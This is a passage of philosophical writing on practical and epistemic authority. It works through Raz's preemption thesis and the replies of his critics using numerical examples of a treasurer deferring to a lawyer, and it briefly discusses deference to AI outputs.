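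Spamann and Klöhn varied sympathy as well as precedent, so their design could in principle show whether a precedent reduces the influence of sympathy. But they had only 32 judges in four groups, or about eight in each. Sympathy is also the wrong consideration to test, because it was legally irrelevant and the judges should have set it aside with or without a precedent. A legal argument that the earlier court had taken into account would be a better choice, because the court's ruling is supposed to replace reasons of that kind.

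Watching what judges read would not settle the question either. In *Judges in the Lab*, a computer recorded how each judge used the briefs, the statute and the precedent. A judge who never opened the opposing brief was probably not weighing its arguments, but one who read it carefully might still have treated the precedent as final, because on Raz's account people may think about reasons they may not act on.

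Sympathy's lack of effect on GPT-4o's decisions is equally ambiguous. The model may have set sympathy aside because of the precedent, or it may never have given sympathy any weight in cases like this one. Researchers could learn more by choosing an argument that changes the model's decisions when there is no precedent, then checking whether it still does when they add one.

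## Whether following an authority is more accurate than weighing its view

Experiments on judges can show how people respond to a ruling, but not how they should respond. Raz's double-counting argument doesn't settle how the careful tenant should respond either, because she corrects an arbitrator's ruling without counting anything twice. Raz's argument that she should follow the ruling without correcting it, which philosophers call the *track-record argument*, depends on how often she and the arbitrator make mistakes.

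### The argument in numbers

Raz imagines an investor deciding whether to sell some shares. All the investor knows about his financial adviser is that she makes the right decision more often than he does. He could make up his own mind first and then give her view some extra weight, which would change some of his decisions but not others. He would then make mistakes as rarely as she does when he follows her, but at his own higher rate when he overrules her. His overall record would therefore be worse than hers, and Raz concludes that the investor can match it only by letting her judgement replace his own.

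Suppose the charity's lawyer and its treasurer each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about deeds. The lawyer gets 90 right and the treasurer gets 70. Their errors are independent, so the treasurer is as likely to be right when the lawyer is wrong as when she is right.

| | Lawyer right | Lawyer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Treasurer right | 63 | 7 |
| Treasurer wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions. He is right on 7 of these, about 21 per cent, and she is right on the other 27. If he always follows her, he scores 90. If he overrules her in a random quarter of their disagreements, he loses a quarter of the 27 and gains a quarter of the 7, so his score falls to 85.

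The danger is greater than Raz's wording suggests. A treasurer who knows that he is wrong 30 per cent of the time may underestimate the risk of occasionally trusting himself over the authority. He can overrule her only when they disagree, and in those cases he is wrong 79 per cent of the time.

### When overruling pays

People usually overrule an expert because something makes them think the expert is wrong. For the treasurer, this might be a strong feeling of certainty or a misquoted clause in the lawyer's letter. Overruling her on such a sign improves his score only if the sign appears in more cases where she is wrong than where she is right. Because she is wrong in 7 of these cases and right in 27, the sign must be more than 27/7, or about 3.9, times as likely to appear when she is wrong as when she is right.

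Many informative signs fail this test. Suppose he feels certain of his own view in 4 of the 7 cases where she is wrong and he is right, and in 9 of the 27 where the reverse is true. He is then about 1.7 times as likely to feel certain when she is wrong as when she is right, but if he acts on that certainty he gains 4 answers, loses 9 and scores 85. A misquoted clause might turn up in 4 of the 7 cases and only 1 of the 27. If he overrules her only when he finds one, he scores 93, which is more than she does.

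The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey has proposed policies of this kind, such as deferring to an authority unless one knows, or is sure, that the authority is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that laypeople can rarely know this. Following the German philosopher Thomas Grundmann, he adds that they are often certain of things that are false, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. This is a good reply to a rule that relies on feeling sure, but a weaker one to a rule that relies on knowing, because a layperson can compare a quotation with the deed as well as a lawyer can.

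The ratio of 27/7 also gives a value for the epistemic threshold that Perry described. The treasurer's usual odds of being right are 7 to 3. A sign that is 27/7 times as likely when he is right and she is wrong as in the reverse case raises his odds to 9 to 1, the same as the lawyer's. So he should overrule her when his own evidence makes him more than 90 per cent sure, before he counts her opinion. This holds only if he is right nine times out of ten when he feels 90 per cent sure. If the lawyer were right only 80 per cent of the time, the threshold would be 80 per cent.

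Raz can accept all of this. If the treasurer can pick out questions on which he is more reliable than the lawyer, she has no authority over him on those questions, just as the government may have none over the pharmacologist on drug safety. By the track-record argument, he should then defer wherever he has no good way of spotting her mistakes. Raz stipulates that his investor is in this position, knowing only that his adviser errs less than he does, but the treasurer may know more about the lawyer.

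### From decisions to beliefs

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). An epistemic authority is roughly what earlier sections called a theoretical authority. On her view, the fact that such an authority believes something is a reason to believe it, and this reason replaces a person's other reasons for and against believing it.

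Keren explains in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that Zagzebski adapts the normal justification thesis to belief. Under this version, a person is justified in believing something on another's authority if she conscientiously judges that doing so is more likely to lead her to a true belief and away from a false one than working out the answer herself. Zagzebski then uses the track-record argument to show that replacing one's own reasons with the authority's view meets this standard better than adding that view to them.

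But the track-record argument considers only which answer a person gives, not how confidently. When the lawyer and the treasurer agree, they are right on 63 of 66 questions, so her agreement should make him about 95 per cent confident. When they disagree, she is right on 27 of 34, so he should be only about 79 per cent confident in her answer. If he has replaced his evidence with her opinion, he will be 90 per cent confident in both cases, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree.

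A treasurer who replaces his own evidence with the authority's opinion will still give the same yes-or-no answers as one who weighs her opinion correctly, because 79 per cent confidence still favours her view. The difference matters when a decision depends on how sure he is. Suppose a wrong payment would be so costly that he should pay only if at least 85 per cent sure. If he weighs her opinion, he pays when they both say yes and asks for a second opinion when they disagree. If he has replaced his own evidence, he pays whenever she says yes.

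Forecasters often measure this kind of accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between someone's confidence and the truth. A perfect score is 0. If the treasurer relies only on himself and is always 70 per cent confident, he scores 0.21. Replacing his judgement with the lawyer's lowers this to 0.090, and weighing the two correctly lowers it to 0.084. Most of the improvement therefore comes from listening to her at all, and following Zagzebski's rule instead of weighing correctly makes his score only 0.006 worse in this example.

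Her rule is stricter than the one Raz adopted in 2006, under which a directive excludes only the reasons against what it requires. If the treasurer applied Raz's rule to his beliefs, her agreement could raise his confidence to 95 per cent, but her disagreement couldn't lower it below 90. He would score 0.088, slightly better than under Zagzebski's rule. He would also be overconfident, averaging about 94 per cent confidence in answers that are right 90 per cent of the time.

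### Suspending judgement

Keren accepts that authorities give people preemptive reasons for belief, but he doesn't think the track-record argument shows that they do. Raz's investor has only two options, since putting off the decision amounts to keeping the shares. Someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. Keren points out that a person who does this in some of the cases where they disagree with the expert can make fewer mistakes than the expert.

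If the treasurer suspends judgement on all 34 disagreements, he ends up with 3 false beliefs instead of 10, but also 63 true beliefs instead of 90. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad false beliefs are. Suppose a false belief does *c* times as much harm as a true belief does good. Following the lawyer on the disagreements then has a net value of 27 − 7*c*, so it is better than suspending judgement only if *c* is less than 27/7. A treasurer who thinks false beliefs are five times as bad as true ones are good should believe the lawyer when he agrees with her and suspend judgement when he doesn't.

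Zagzebski's argument therefore needs the assumption that falsehood isn't much worse than ignorance. Keren notes that Raz's original argument makes a similar assumption about money, that selling shares one should have kept costs as much as keeping shares one should have sold. But Keren's objection applies only to all-or-nothing belief. If beliefs come in degrees and suspending judgement means being 50 per cent confident, the treasurer would be less accurate suspending judgement after a disagreement than staying 79 per cent confident.

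Keren also rejects Zagzebski's standard of justification. In his example, "ignorant Al" knows that he will very probably answer a question wrongly, and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to be wrong. Sue's answer would be Al's best choice if he had to act on one, but that doesn't justify him in *believing* it. If someone asked how he knew the answer was right, he could hardly justify it by saying that he was even more likely to be wrong than Sue.

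Keren traces this to a difference between orders and testimony. A legislature that tells people to drive on the left gives them a new reason to do so. Testimony can only pass on reasons the speaker already has, so if she has no good reason for her belief, neither do the people who believe her. To be justified in believing on authority, a person therefore needs grounds for thinking that the authority has good reasons. It isn't enough that the authority is the better of two poor judges.

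Keren's own case for preemption starts from trust. Parents who trust a babysitter see a reason not to fill the house with cameras. Similarly, he argues, someone who trusts a speaker sees a reason not to check her statement against all the other evidence just as a precaution. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, answers that trust comes in degrees, so a listener can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. He also objects that Keren shows at most what trusting someone involves, not that it is rational to trust her so completely. Both points seem right. A treasurer who is 79 per cent confident in an answer he would have rejected on his own already trusts his lawyer a great deal.

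### Evidence that a better judge has already assessed

In *Epistemic Authority*, Jan Constantin and Grundmann defend preemption through the idea of a *defeater*, which is information that removes or weakens the ground for relying on a source. Someone who weighs herself and then learns that the scales are broken has no new evidence about her weight, but she can no longer rely on the reading. They argue that an authority's belief affects a layperson's own reasoning in a similar way. It gives him good reason to think that someone better at the task has already evaluated his evidence, so he should stop relying directly on that evidence. They call this *source-sensitive defeat* because it undermines the source of his belief, his own assessment of the evidence.

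Hexsel sets out their argument in steps, which apply to the treasurer as follows.

1. Suppose that he may give his own evidence about the deed some weight after hearing the lawyer's view.
2. His confidence will then differ from hers, if only slightly.
3. But he has reason to believe that she is better at collecting and evaluating the evidence, and so that her confidence is more accurate than his.
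4. He would then be adopting a level of confidence that he has reason to think less accurate than another he could adopt, which is irrational.
5. So he may not give his own evidence any weight.

Lackey objects to the second step. She thinks the treasurer could give his own evidence some weight and still reach exactly the lawyer's view, if he gives the lawyer's opinion enough weight. Hexsel answers that evidence with any weight must move the treasurer's confidence a little, and he is right about exact degrees of confidence. Lackey would be right if they were discussing only yes-or-no answers, since in the 90/70 example a treasurer who weighs correctly still gives the lawyer's answer after every disagreement.

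The third step is weaker. The lawyer's confidence is more accurate than the treasurer's was *before* he heard from her. But if he weighs her opinion, his new confidence draws on both their judgements, and in the example it is more accurate than hers. Constantin and Grundmann can avoid this result only if the lawyer's view already includes everything the treasurer's could add.

Following an authority is sometimes as accurate as weighing her view against one's own. Suppose a treasurer learned all he knows about deeds from a handbook that a lawyer wrote, and he misremembers a quarter of it. Over 200 yes-or-no questions, he agrees with her on 150, of which she gets 135 right, and disagrees on 50, of which she gets 45 right. He is right 70 per cent of the time. She is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not he agrees with her, so he loses no accuracy by ignoring his own view. If he took their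 agreement as confirmation and became 95 per cent confident, he would be counting her opinion twice.

The dispute about accuracy therefore depends on whether his own view gives him any further information about the answer once he knows what the lawyer thinks, and the two success rates don't show whether it does. Those who want his evidence replaced have to assume that his view adds nothing, while those who want him to weigh it have to assume that it adds something and that he can tell roughly how much.

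The two possible mistakes worsen the treasurer's Brier score by about the same amount. If his errors are independent of the lawyer's and he ignores his own view, his score is 0.090 instead of 0.084. If his views come from her handbook and he treats them as independent, it is 0.095 instead of 0.090. A real treasurer is probably between these two cases, because he has read the deed himself but learned to read deeds partly from lawyers.

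In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz add assumptions from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, to Grundmann's formal definitions of authority and preemption. They argue that preemption is then false. The handbook example suggests that such an argument must assume something about how the layperson's errors are related to the authority's, because two people's reliability alone doesn't determine whether either can learn from the other.

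### The total evidence view

Lackey (2018) and Katherine Dormandy (2018) defend versions of the *total evidence view*, on which people should add an expert's opinion to their own evidence instead of letting it replace that evidence. Lackey had already argued in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's. The 90/70 example and the handbook support this claim, since the success rates are the same in both but the best policy differs.

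Dormandy considers a person who already has a good reason for a belief and then learns that an authority shares the belief. As Jäger reports her argument, the person's reason and the authority's opinion together usually support the belief better than the authority's opinion alone, provided that the two are consistent, logically independent and don't make each other less probable. The treasurer with the handbook can meet all these conditions even though his own view adds nothing to the lawyer's, so the argument also requires that the person's reason carry information the authority's opinion doesn't already reflect.

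Jäger thinks this is often the case, because authorities don't know everything. He retells a story from the philosopher Józef Maria Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński followed him. Jäger suggests that Bocheński probably had good reasons that the instructor didn't know. The story illustrates this problem, but it less clearly supports weighing the instructor's view instead of following it. The instructor knew the route by heart, so Bocheński may well have been right to follow him even if his own reasons were good.

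Constantin and Grundmann's theory allows for evidence that the authority has overlooked. In Hexsel's slightly narrower version, a layperson must set aside his evidence on the expert's subject only if he has no reason to believe that the expert ignored it. If the treasurer finds minutes of a founders' meeting that the lawyer never saw, he may take them into account. He could still misjudge what they prove, so the safest course is to send them to her and ask again.

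The theory also lets laypeople check some claims for themselves. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layman looks up on a clear night and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann allow him to rely on his own observation, because looking is at least as good a method as the astronomer's. The question then falls outside her authority. Jäger objects that she would also lose her authority if the layman did see the comet, and he finds it odd that a successful prediction should discredit her. But she can lose authority over a question without being discredited. The layman had to rely on her prediction before that night, but once he has looked, he no longer needs it.

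### Reasons and understanding

Jäger's other objections don't depend on how often people get the right answer. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he calls Zagzebski's position a "Hobbesian approach", because she wants people to receive beliefs from an authority much as Hobbes wanted them to receive commands. He contrasts this with a *Socratic* authority, who helps people understand a subject by giving them new reasons and showing them how their old ones fit together. A good teacher wants her pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, rather than replace their reasons with the fact that she disagrees.

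A treasurer who understands why a software licence counts as equipment can work out whether a rented telescope does, while one who has only the lawyer's verdict has to ask her again. Understanding is therefore an advantage, but he can gain it without giving up preemption. According to Jäger, Zagzebski says that people who replace their reasons don't have to ignore them. The treasurer could accept the lawyer's answer as final, ask her to explain it, and study the explanation until he understood it.

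Jäger doubts that a person can, in practice, keep a reason in mind, still think it a good one, and yet not let it support his belief. Raz's soldier doesn't face this difficulty, because he can think the order mistaken and still obey it. The treasurer would have to control what his belief rests on, which is harder than controlling what he does. Jäger and Dormandy also argue that disconnecting a belief from a good reason that already supported it would be a step backwards.

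These objections have led some philosophers to look for weaker forms of preemption. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* argues that several of them can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. In the 90/70 example, the layperson could do so only if he had some sign of the authority's mistakes that passed the 27/7 test.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) adapts the total evidence view to people who rely on AI outputs. Under its rule, users should defer to an AI system by default, but withhold or reconsider deference when the question lies outside the system's tested subject, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

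If the treasurer applied the same rule to his lawyer, he would behave much as Constantin and Grundmann recommend. They too restrict an authority to her own subject and let a layperson use evidence that she has missed. The two approaches can still differ when none of Lange's four situations arises and the treasurer reads the deed differently from the lawyer. If he weighs her view with his own, he should be less confident in her answer than if they had agreed. But if deferring means adopting her level of confidence, his disagreement doesn't affect how confident he is, and Lange's rule is hard to distinguish from limited preemption.

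In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, published the same year, Jarczewski (2025) asks what people who reject preemption should say about duties towards those who know better. The 90/70 example suggests that weighing can be demanding. Before he asks the lawyer, the treasurer is 70 per cent confident in his own answer. If she disagrees and he knows nothing else relevant, his confidence should fall to 21 per cent. He has kept his own evidence, but he is no freer to keep believing his answer than if he had let her opinion replace it.

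## Obvious mistakes and false authorities

The treasurer who scores 90 by following his lawyer knows that she is right nine times in ten. Most people know far less about how reliable the authorities they follow are. Sometimes a directive also looks so plainly wrong that the authority's good average record seems irrelevant.

### Great mistakes and clear mistakes

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz uses the example of a long addition to distinguish great mistakes from clear ones. Suppose a clerk adds up thirty invoices and reports a total of £48,212. If one invoice is for £17.50 and the rest are in whole pounds, the total must end in 50 pence, so anyone who glances at the list can see that the total is wrong. The mistake is clear, but it may amount to only 50 pence. If the clerk instead read £9,000 as £4,000, his total is £5,000 too low, but nothing about the figure looks odd, and someone has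 to add up the invoices again to find the mistake.

An exception for great mistakes would defeat the purpose of having an authority, because subjects would have to redo the authority's reasoning every time to learn whether it was badly wrong, just as one must redo a sum to learn whether the total is far off. Raz was willing to consider an exception for clear mistakes, which subjects can spot at a glance.

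A clear mistake can show the subject that a decision is wrong without showing her what the right one is. The missing 50 pence, for example, shows that the total is wrong but not what it should be. Similarly, suppose the arbitrator writes that the landlord and tenant should split the £1,200 bill equally, then orders the tenant to pay £700. She can see that he has contradicted himself, but not whether he meant half or £700. She should ask him to correct the ruling, because noticing the slip doesn't make her a better judge of who should pay for the boiler.

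What looks like a clear mistake may also have an explanation. Perhaps the clerk rounds every total down to the nearest pound. A subject who thinks she has spotted an obvious error should therefore ask why someone better at the task didn't notice it.

Jewish law contains an exception of this kind. According to *Windows onto Jewish Legal Culture*, the sages required everyone to comply with the rulings of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, and generally did not let scholars who disagreed act on their own opinions. But in rare cases of "an obvious and objective mistake", they forbade a sage to follow the ruling.

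### Whether the exception lets weighing back in

A subject who notices the missing 50 pence has no total of her own to weigh against the clerk's, so this exception leaves preemption intact. It also follows from the reasoning that supports preemption. Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, classes Raz's account among theories that tell people to use a suboptimal way of deciding because it gives the best results in the long run. If subjects can spot certain errors with almost no effort and few false alarms, they will do better in the long run by following the authority except when they spot such an error.

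A mistake in arithmetic, such as a missing decimal point, can be obvious however small it is. Practical directives seldom contain mistakes of this kind, and a moral mistake is often clear only because it is so serious. Suppose the officer who told Jeremy to take the van orders him to shoot a prisoner instead. Jeremy can see at once that the order is wrong because the wrong is so great. To recognise this, he has to know something about the value of the prisoner's life and about what could justify taking it.

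Perry argues in *Second-Order Reasons* that some common second-order reasons require this kind of familiarity with the values at stake. If "clearly wrong" means that the subject is very confident the directive is wrong, whatever her confidence rests on, then the exception is just a high setting of Perry's epistemic threshold.

Raz can also deal with the case of the prisoner by denying that an officer's orders ever exclude reasons against murder. Jeremy would then be refusing because of a reason he was always free to act on. That seems right about murder, but it doesn't cover a plainly foolish order within the officer's ordinary powers, such as an order to march into a flooded river. To exempt Jeremy from that order, Raz must let him assess the danger, which is what the officer was supposed to do for him.

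The exception therefore preserves preemption only when a subject can detect the error without judging the merits. If she has to judge them, she is again doing some weighing, though much less than if she reconsidered every order.

An exception for clear mistakes also works less well for authorities that settle disputes. If a tenant may ignore any arbitrator's ruling she finds clearly wrong, her landlord may too, and they will probably disagree about which rulings those are. They need someone else, such as an appeal court, to decide whether the arbitrator made a clear mistake. A cook who follows a food inspector's advice doesn't have this problem, because she can ignore obviously mistaken advice without reopening a dispute.

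### Mistakes and limits on jurisdiction

Suppose the landlord and tenant asked the arbitrator only about the boiler, but he also orders the tenant to repaint the kitchen. She need not obey, even if the kitchen needs painting and she is the one who should do it, because he has gone beyond his *jurisdiction*, the range of questions he has authority to settle. A directive within an authority's jurisdiction, however, can bind people even if it is mistaken.

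Another difference is that an exception for clear mistakes applies only to errors that the tenant can see. But the order to repaint may have no force even if the parties' agreement is so badly drafted that only a lawyer could tell whether it covers the kitchen.

Whether an authority has jurisdiction is a separate question from whether its decision is clearly wrong, and the view that no authority has jurisdiction to make a clearly wrong decision merges the two. Courts that review specialist tribunals come close to this view when they ask whether a decision was reasonable. On a strict reading of Raz, a court should ask only whether the tribunal had legitimate authority over the question and, if it did, leave the answer alone. Merging the questions also hides how much the subject has to work out for herself. The tenant can read the agreement to learn that the kitchen is outside the arbitrator's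 jurisdiction, but she has to think about boilers herself to learn that his ruling on the boiler is unreasonable.

### Experts who abuse trust

*Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (Lackey 2021) considers authorities who use people's deference to harm them. One of Lackey's examples, as Hexsel recounts it, is an American gynaecologist who sexually assaulted thousands of patients over thirty years. Such a doctor can exploit the deference to doctors that his patients have learned since childhood. When a patient objects, he assures her that the procedure is standard practice. That is a claim about gynaecology, so if his word replaces her own reasons on that subject, she seems bound to conclude that he is not assaulting her.

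Hexsel defends preemption by pointing out that Constantin and Grundmann's rule applies only when a layperson finds out what an authority *believes*. The doctor is lying when he says the procedure is standard, so the layperson can't have found out that he believes it is. This is correct, but it doesn't help her decide whether the doctor is honest, because a liar can say the same words as an honest doctor.

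Hexsel recognizes that this reply may look like a technicality and adds a better one. If the assault began before the doctor spoke, she already has good reason to doubt his sincerity, and so no good reason to think his words express an expert's opinion. If he gave his assurance before the assault, she may have had no reason to doubt it then, but his later conduct is evidence that he lied.

The preemption rule would exclude the patient's evidence of dishonesty if it depended on medical knowledge, though it often doesn't. Any layperson can understand why it is suspicious for a doctor to send the nurse out of the room, ask the patient to tell nobody, or refuse to write down what he did. But a patient may have only a feeling that no real examination would be like this. That feeling is partly a judgement about medicine, and a rule that excludes it would be dangerous.

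Someone who weighs can count her unease, together with other small doubts, before she has established that the doctor is dishonest. But if she thinks doctors are almost never wrong about what is standard, his assurance may still outweigh her unease. Under either view, she can stop the examination before she has made up her mind. If she stops it unnecessarily, she will need another appointment, but continuing could be far worse, so even a modest suspicion is reason enough to leave.

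### Judgements that sound outrageous

An honest expert may also say something that strikes a layperson as absurd. Lackey had objected that preemption leaves the layperson no means of rejecting such a statement, because the expert's judgement replaces the very reasons that make it seem absurd. Grundmann accepts this consequence in *Preemptive Authority* (2021). He argues that a layperson should not reject an expert's judgement merely because it sounds outrageous, since her sense of what is outrageous comes from her own poor grasp of the subject. For example, physicists have established that a moving clock runs slow, which sounds absurd to most people at first.

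The more reliable a listener takes a speaker to be, the less an outrageous statement should shake her trust. Suppose an expert's false statements sound absurd five times as often as her true ones. If the expert is right 99 per cent of the time, the odds that a given statement is false are 1 to 99, and they rise to 5 to 99 when it sounds absurd, so the statement is still about 95 per cent likely to be true. If she is right only 90 per cent of the time, an absurd-sounding statement has about a 36 per cent chance of being false, which is enough to justify asking someone else.

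Grundmann's advice is therefore sound for sciences with an excellent record, but less sound for fields whose experts are often wrong. It also doesn't apply to statements that a layperson can check. A financial adviser's recommendation to put a pension into lottery tickets is outrageous, and her client needs only school arithmetic to see that the tickets lose money on average.

### Knowing who has authority

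A patient can't benefit from deferring to good doctors if she can't tell them from bad ones. Raz's requirement that legitimacy be knowable addresses this problem for authority over action. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) tests the requirement with the example of a yacht club board that bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Under this requirement, a member must be able to discover that she will do better by following the board's rules than by judging such matters herself, but she doesn't have to work out whether the toys are dangerous.

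Placani gives three reasons to doubt that subjects can discover this. She first distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. The normal justification thesis gives the member a reason to *treat* the board's rules as binding. Placani argues that treating them this way is only acceptance, which leaves open whether the board really is legitimate. Similarly, a man who keeps his watch five minutes fast may catch more trains by acting as if it were right.

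This objection seems mistaken. On Raz's theory, the board's legitimacy depends largely on whether members do better by following it, so evidence that they do is also evidence that the board is legitimate. A watch's accuracy, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether its owner benefits from trusting it. Evidence that members do better may not quite establish the board's legitimacy, because Raz allows that legitimacy sometimes has further moral conditions.

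The independence condition causes more trouble. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide about them. If deciding for herself is important to her, she must weigh that against getting a better answer, and sometimes nobody can rank the two. Raz conceded that it is then undetermined whether she is subject to the authority, a result he called uncomfortable. Placani takes it to mean that she may be unable to know whether the condition is met. Raz could accept that and conclude that the board has no authority over her on that matter. But authority would then be uncertain on the personal questions where people most want to know whether they must obey.

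Finally, Placani argues that Raz never fully explains the "right reason" that authorities are supposed to help people follow. To test the board, the member needs some idea of what a well-run marina is like, and members with different values will have different ideas. The member may also not know which reasons a rule has replaced or how much weight the board gave them. Placani cites the legal philosopher Margaret Martin, who sees a conflict between asking subjects to keep assessing an authority and telling them to leave the underlying reasons to it.

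The conflict is less serious than it looks, because the member can obey the rule and still count accidents in the marina. She also doesn't need a complete theory of good management. Kirby quotes Raz's remark that people can come to recognise an authority by reflecting on particular events, even if they can't state exactly what convinced them. But fairness is harder to measure than accidents. If the board must divide a few moorings between racing crews and families, members who disagree about what is fair will also disagree about whether the board has judged well. Placani's objection is strongest in cases like this, and much of politics is closer to dividing moorings than to counting accidents.

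*Against Deference to Authority* suggests a less demanding basis for obedience. On its account, law can still help citizens conform to reason better than they would by deliberating, but they obey out of justified habit, not because the law gives them exclusionary reasons. These habits differ widely from person to person. A member who has found the board sensible for years could follow its rules until something makes her stop and think. But the habit has to be justified. The predatory doctor's patients also had a habit of deference, and they needed some way to tell when it no longer served them.

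### Choosing between experts

The American legal philosopher Scott Brewer described a hard version of this problem in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). Courts hear scientific experts because judges and jurors lack scientific knowledge. When the experts contradict each other, a judge has to choose between them, and she seems to need the knowledge she lacks. She can compare their qualifications and how they speak, but both may be highly qualified, and a confident manner is easy to practise. Brewer argued that a choice made on such grounds is often arbitrary, even if it turns out to be right. He favoured giving these decisions to people with both training in the science and the legal authority to decide.

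Preemption can't help the judge here, because it requires her to replace her own view with an expert's but doesn't determine *which* expert's. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful about novices in *Experts* (2001). He pointed out that they can sometimes check an expert's record without understanding her methods. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look for it on the predicted day. The treasurer can likewise find out how often courts later agreed with each of two lawyers. Such a record is useful only if it includes the failures and covers questions similar to the one at hand.

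Agreement among experts is another sign, but only if they reached their views independently. Suppose the treasurer has no view of his own and asks three lawyers, each right 80 per cent of the time. Two answer no and one answers yes. If all three worked separately, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of no. If one of the two who answered no copied the other, her answer adds nothing and the odds are even. A novice who counts the answers without asking who copied whom can easily be misled.

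He can also consider what the experts stand to gain. A lawyer whose brother sells software has a motive to say that the deed covers licences, so her opinion is more credible if she says that it doesn't. Interests are a poorer guide in court, where each side usually pays its own expert. Lange's conditions for withholding deference from an AI system include similar signs.

People who weigh an expert's view need these signs as much as people who defer to it, because they have to decide how much weight to give that view. Suppose the treasurer is right 70 per cent of the time and his lawyer 60 per cent, but he believes she is right 90 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent. The table shows how he does over 100 questions if he ignores her, lets her answers replace his own, or weighs them as if she were right 90 per cent of the time.

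| What the treasurer does | Right answers | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the lawyer | 70 | 0.210 |
| Lets her answers replace his | 60 | 0.330 |
| Weighs her answers | 60 | 0.294 |

Weighing limits the damage a little, because he is less confident when they disagree, but he still gives her answer every time. Either way, he would have done better not to ask her.

Weighing the lawyer's answer against his own protects the treasurer more when he has unusually strong evidence. If he is 97 per cent sure of his answer, and such confidence is usually justified, he will overrule even a lawyer he believes to be 90 per cent reliable. If he let her answers replace his own, he would need an exception for clear mistakes to do the same.

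He can also learn from their disagreements if he keeps working out his own answers, even when he doesn't act on them. If the lawyer were as good as he thinks, they would disagree on about 34 questions in 100. In fact they will disagree on about 46, a difference that would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. He can't tell from the count alone whether she is worse than he thought or he is, but he has reason to check her record.

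## Whether knowing better gives anyone the right to decide

Suppose the treasurer checks his lawyer's record and finds that she is right nine times in ten. He would be foolish to ignore her reading of the deed, but if he did, she could hardly complain that he had disobeyed her. Raz's normal justification thesis compares how well people would do with and without an authority, and is meant to show when they have a duty to obey it. Several critics argue that this comparison can show only that obeying would be wise.

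### What Raz's test could justify

Himma argues that being cleverer than other people doesn't entitle anyone to give them orders. He asks what Raz's test is supposed to justify and considers several answers.

Himma thinks the test usually doesn't show when it is in a person's own interest to let someone's directives replace her judgement. If a patient can benefit from her doctor's knowledge by giving his advice great weight, she gains nothing by also giving up her freedom to act on her own assessment. Himma allows exceptions for an adviser she knows to be infallible and sincere, and for a patient so bad at judging her own interests that second-guessing the doctor would be dangerous. But many people with serious illnesses now read the latest research, which a general doctor may not have time to follow, and Himma thinks they are right to check what their doctors tell them.

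This argument assumes that people can weigh advice well. A treasurer who overrules his lawyer too readily loses some of the benefit of her knowledge, and Himma accepts that nobody can determine by reflection alone how often people can safely second-guess an authority.

The test might instead show when people have a *moral duty* to accept an authority. Himma objects that moral duties apply to what people do, not to their attitudes. Raz agrees that the law requires only conduct, so "accepting" an authority would have to mean doing what it requires. Himma answers, as before, that people can also secure the moral benefits by giving directives great weight. He also considers whether the test shows only that accepting an authority is morally *permissible*, but objects that permission to do something is not a reason to do it.

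### The adviser who is never wrong

Raz mostly uses the test to explain legitimacy, the right to rule. Himma's most important objection is to this use. He imagines an adviser who never makes a moral mistake and directs people to do only what morality already requires. Suppose she tells a man to repay a loan. He must repay it, but he would have had to even if she had said nothing, and if he refuses, he wrongs the lender, not her. So even perfect reliability doesn't give him a duty to do something *because she said so*, and neither would the lesser reliability of an authority that is merely more reliable than its subjects.

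Raz can point to cases where a directive changes what people ought to do, as when a legislature decides which side of the road drivers must use. Himma answers that a driver on the wrong side does wrong because she endangers people who are following the rule. The rule's source matters only because other drivers heed it. His answer works well for traffic but less well for taxes. Someone who pays 19 per cent when the law requires 20 endangers nobody, and she had no duty to pay exactly 20 before the legislature chose that figure. Himma could say that she is unfair to other taxpayers, but the legislature's choice still determines what her fair share is.

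Himma also argues that reliability can't explain the right to punish. If a child steals from a neighbour, she wrongs him, but only her parents may punish her, because she owes them obedience. By analogy, a state may punish people for breaking its laws only if they owe the state obedience. Himma adds that Raz's test doesn't limit the penalties, so it would allow a state with excellent parking rules to enforce them with death.

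Raz can answer the point about penalties, because he treats the justification of force as a separate question from authority. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, quote his example of someone who knocks out and locks up people who have a dangerous disease, which may be justified but isn't an exercise of authority over them. A theory of authority therefore needn't include a theory of punishment, but it does need to explain why people owe the authority obedience, and that part of Himma's objection remains.

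### Advice that nobody wrongs you by ignoring

The philosopher Stephen Darwall offers an explanation of what reliability leaves out, based on reasons he calls *second-personal*. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) describes these as reasons that depend on someone's authority to demand an action from another person. In an example from his book *The Second Person Standpoint* (2006), a sergeant orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, a private who ignores it does more than make a mistake, because he in some sense wrongs the sergeant and has to answer to him.

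Darwall argues that authority, valid demands and accountability can be understood only in terms of one another. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, he calls the good results of obeying someone "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority, since they can't establish any of the three. Similarly, a company might benefit from blaming a junior clerk for its losses, but that wouldn't make the losses her fault. Darwall agrees with Raz that a genuine authority's directives preempt other reasons, but he thinks they do so only because the subject is accountable for complying.

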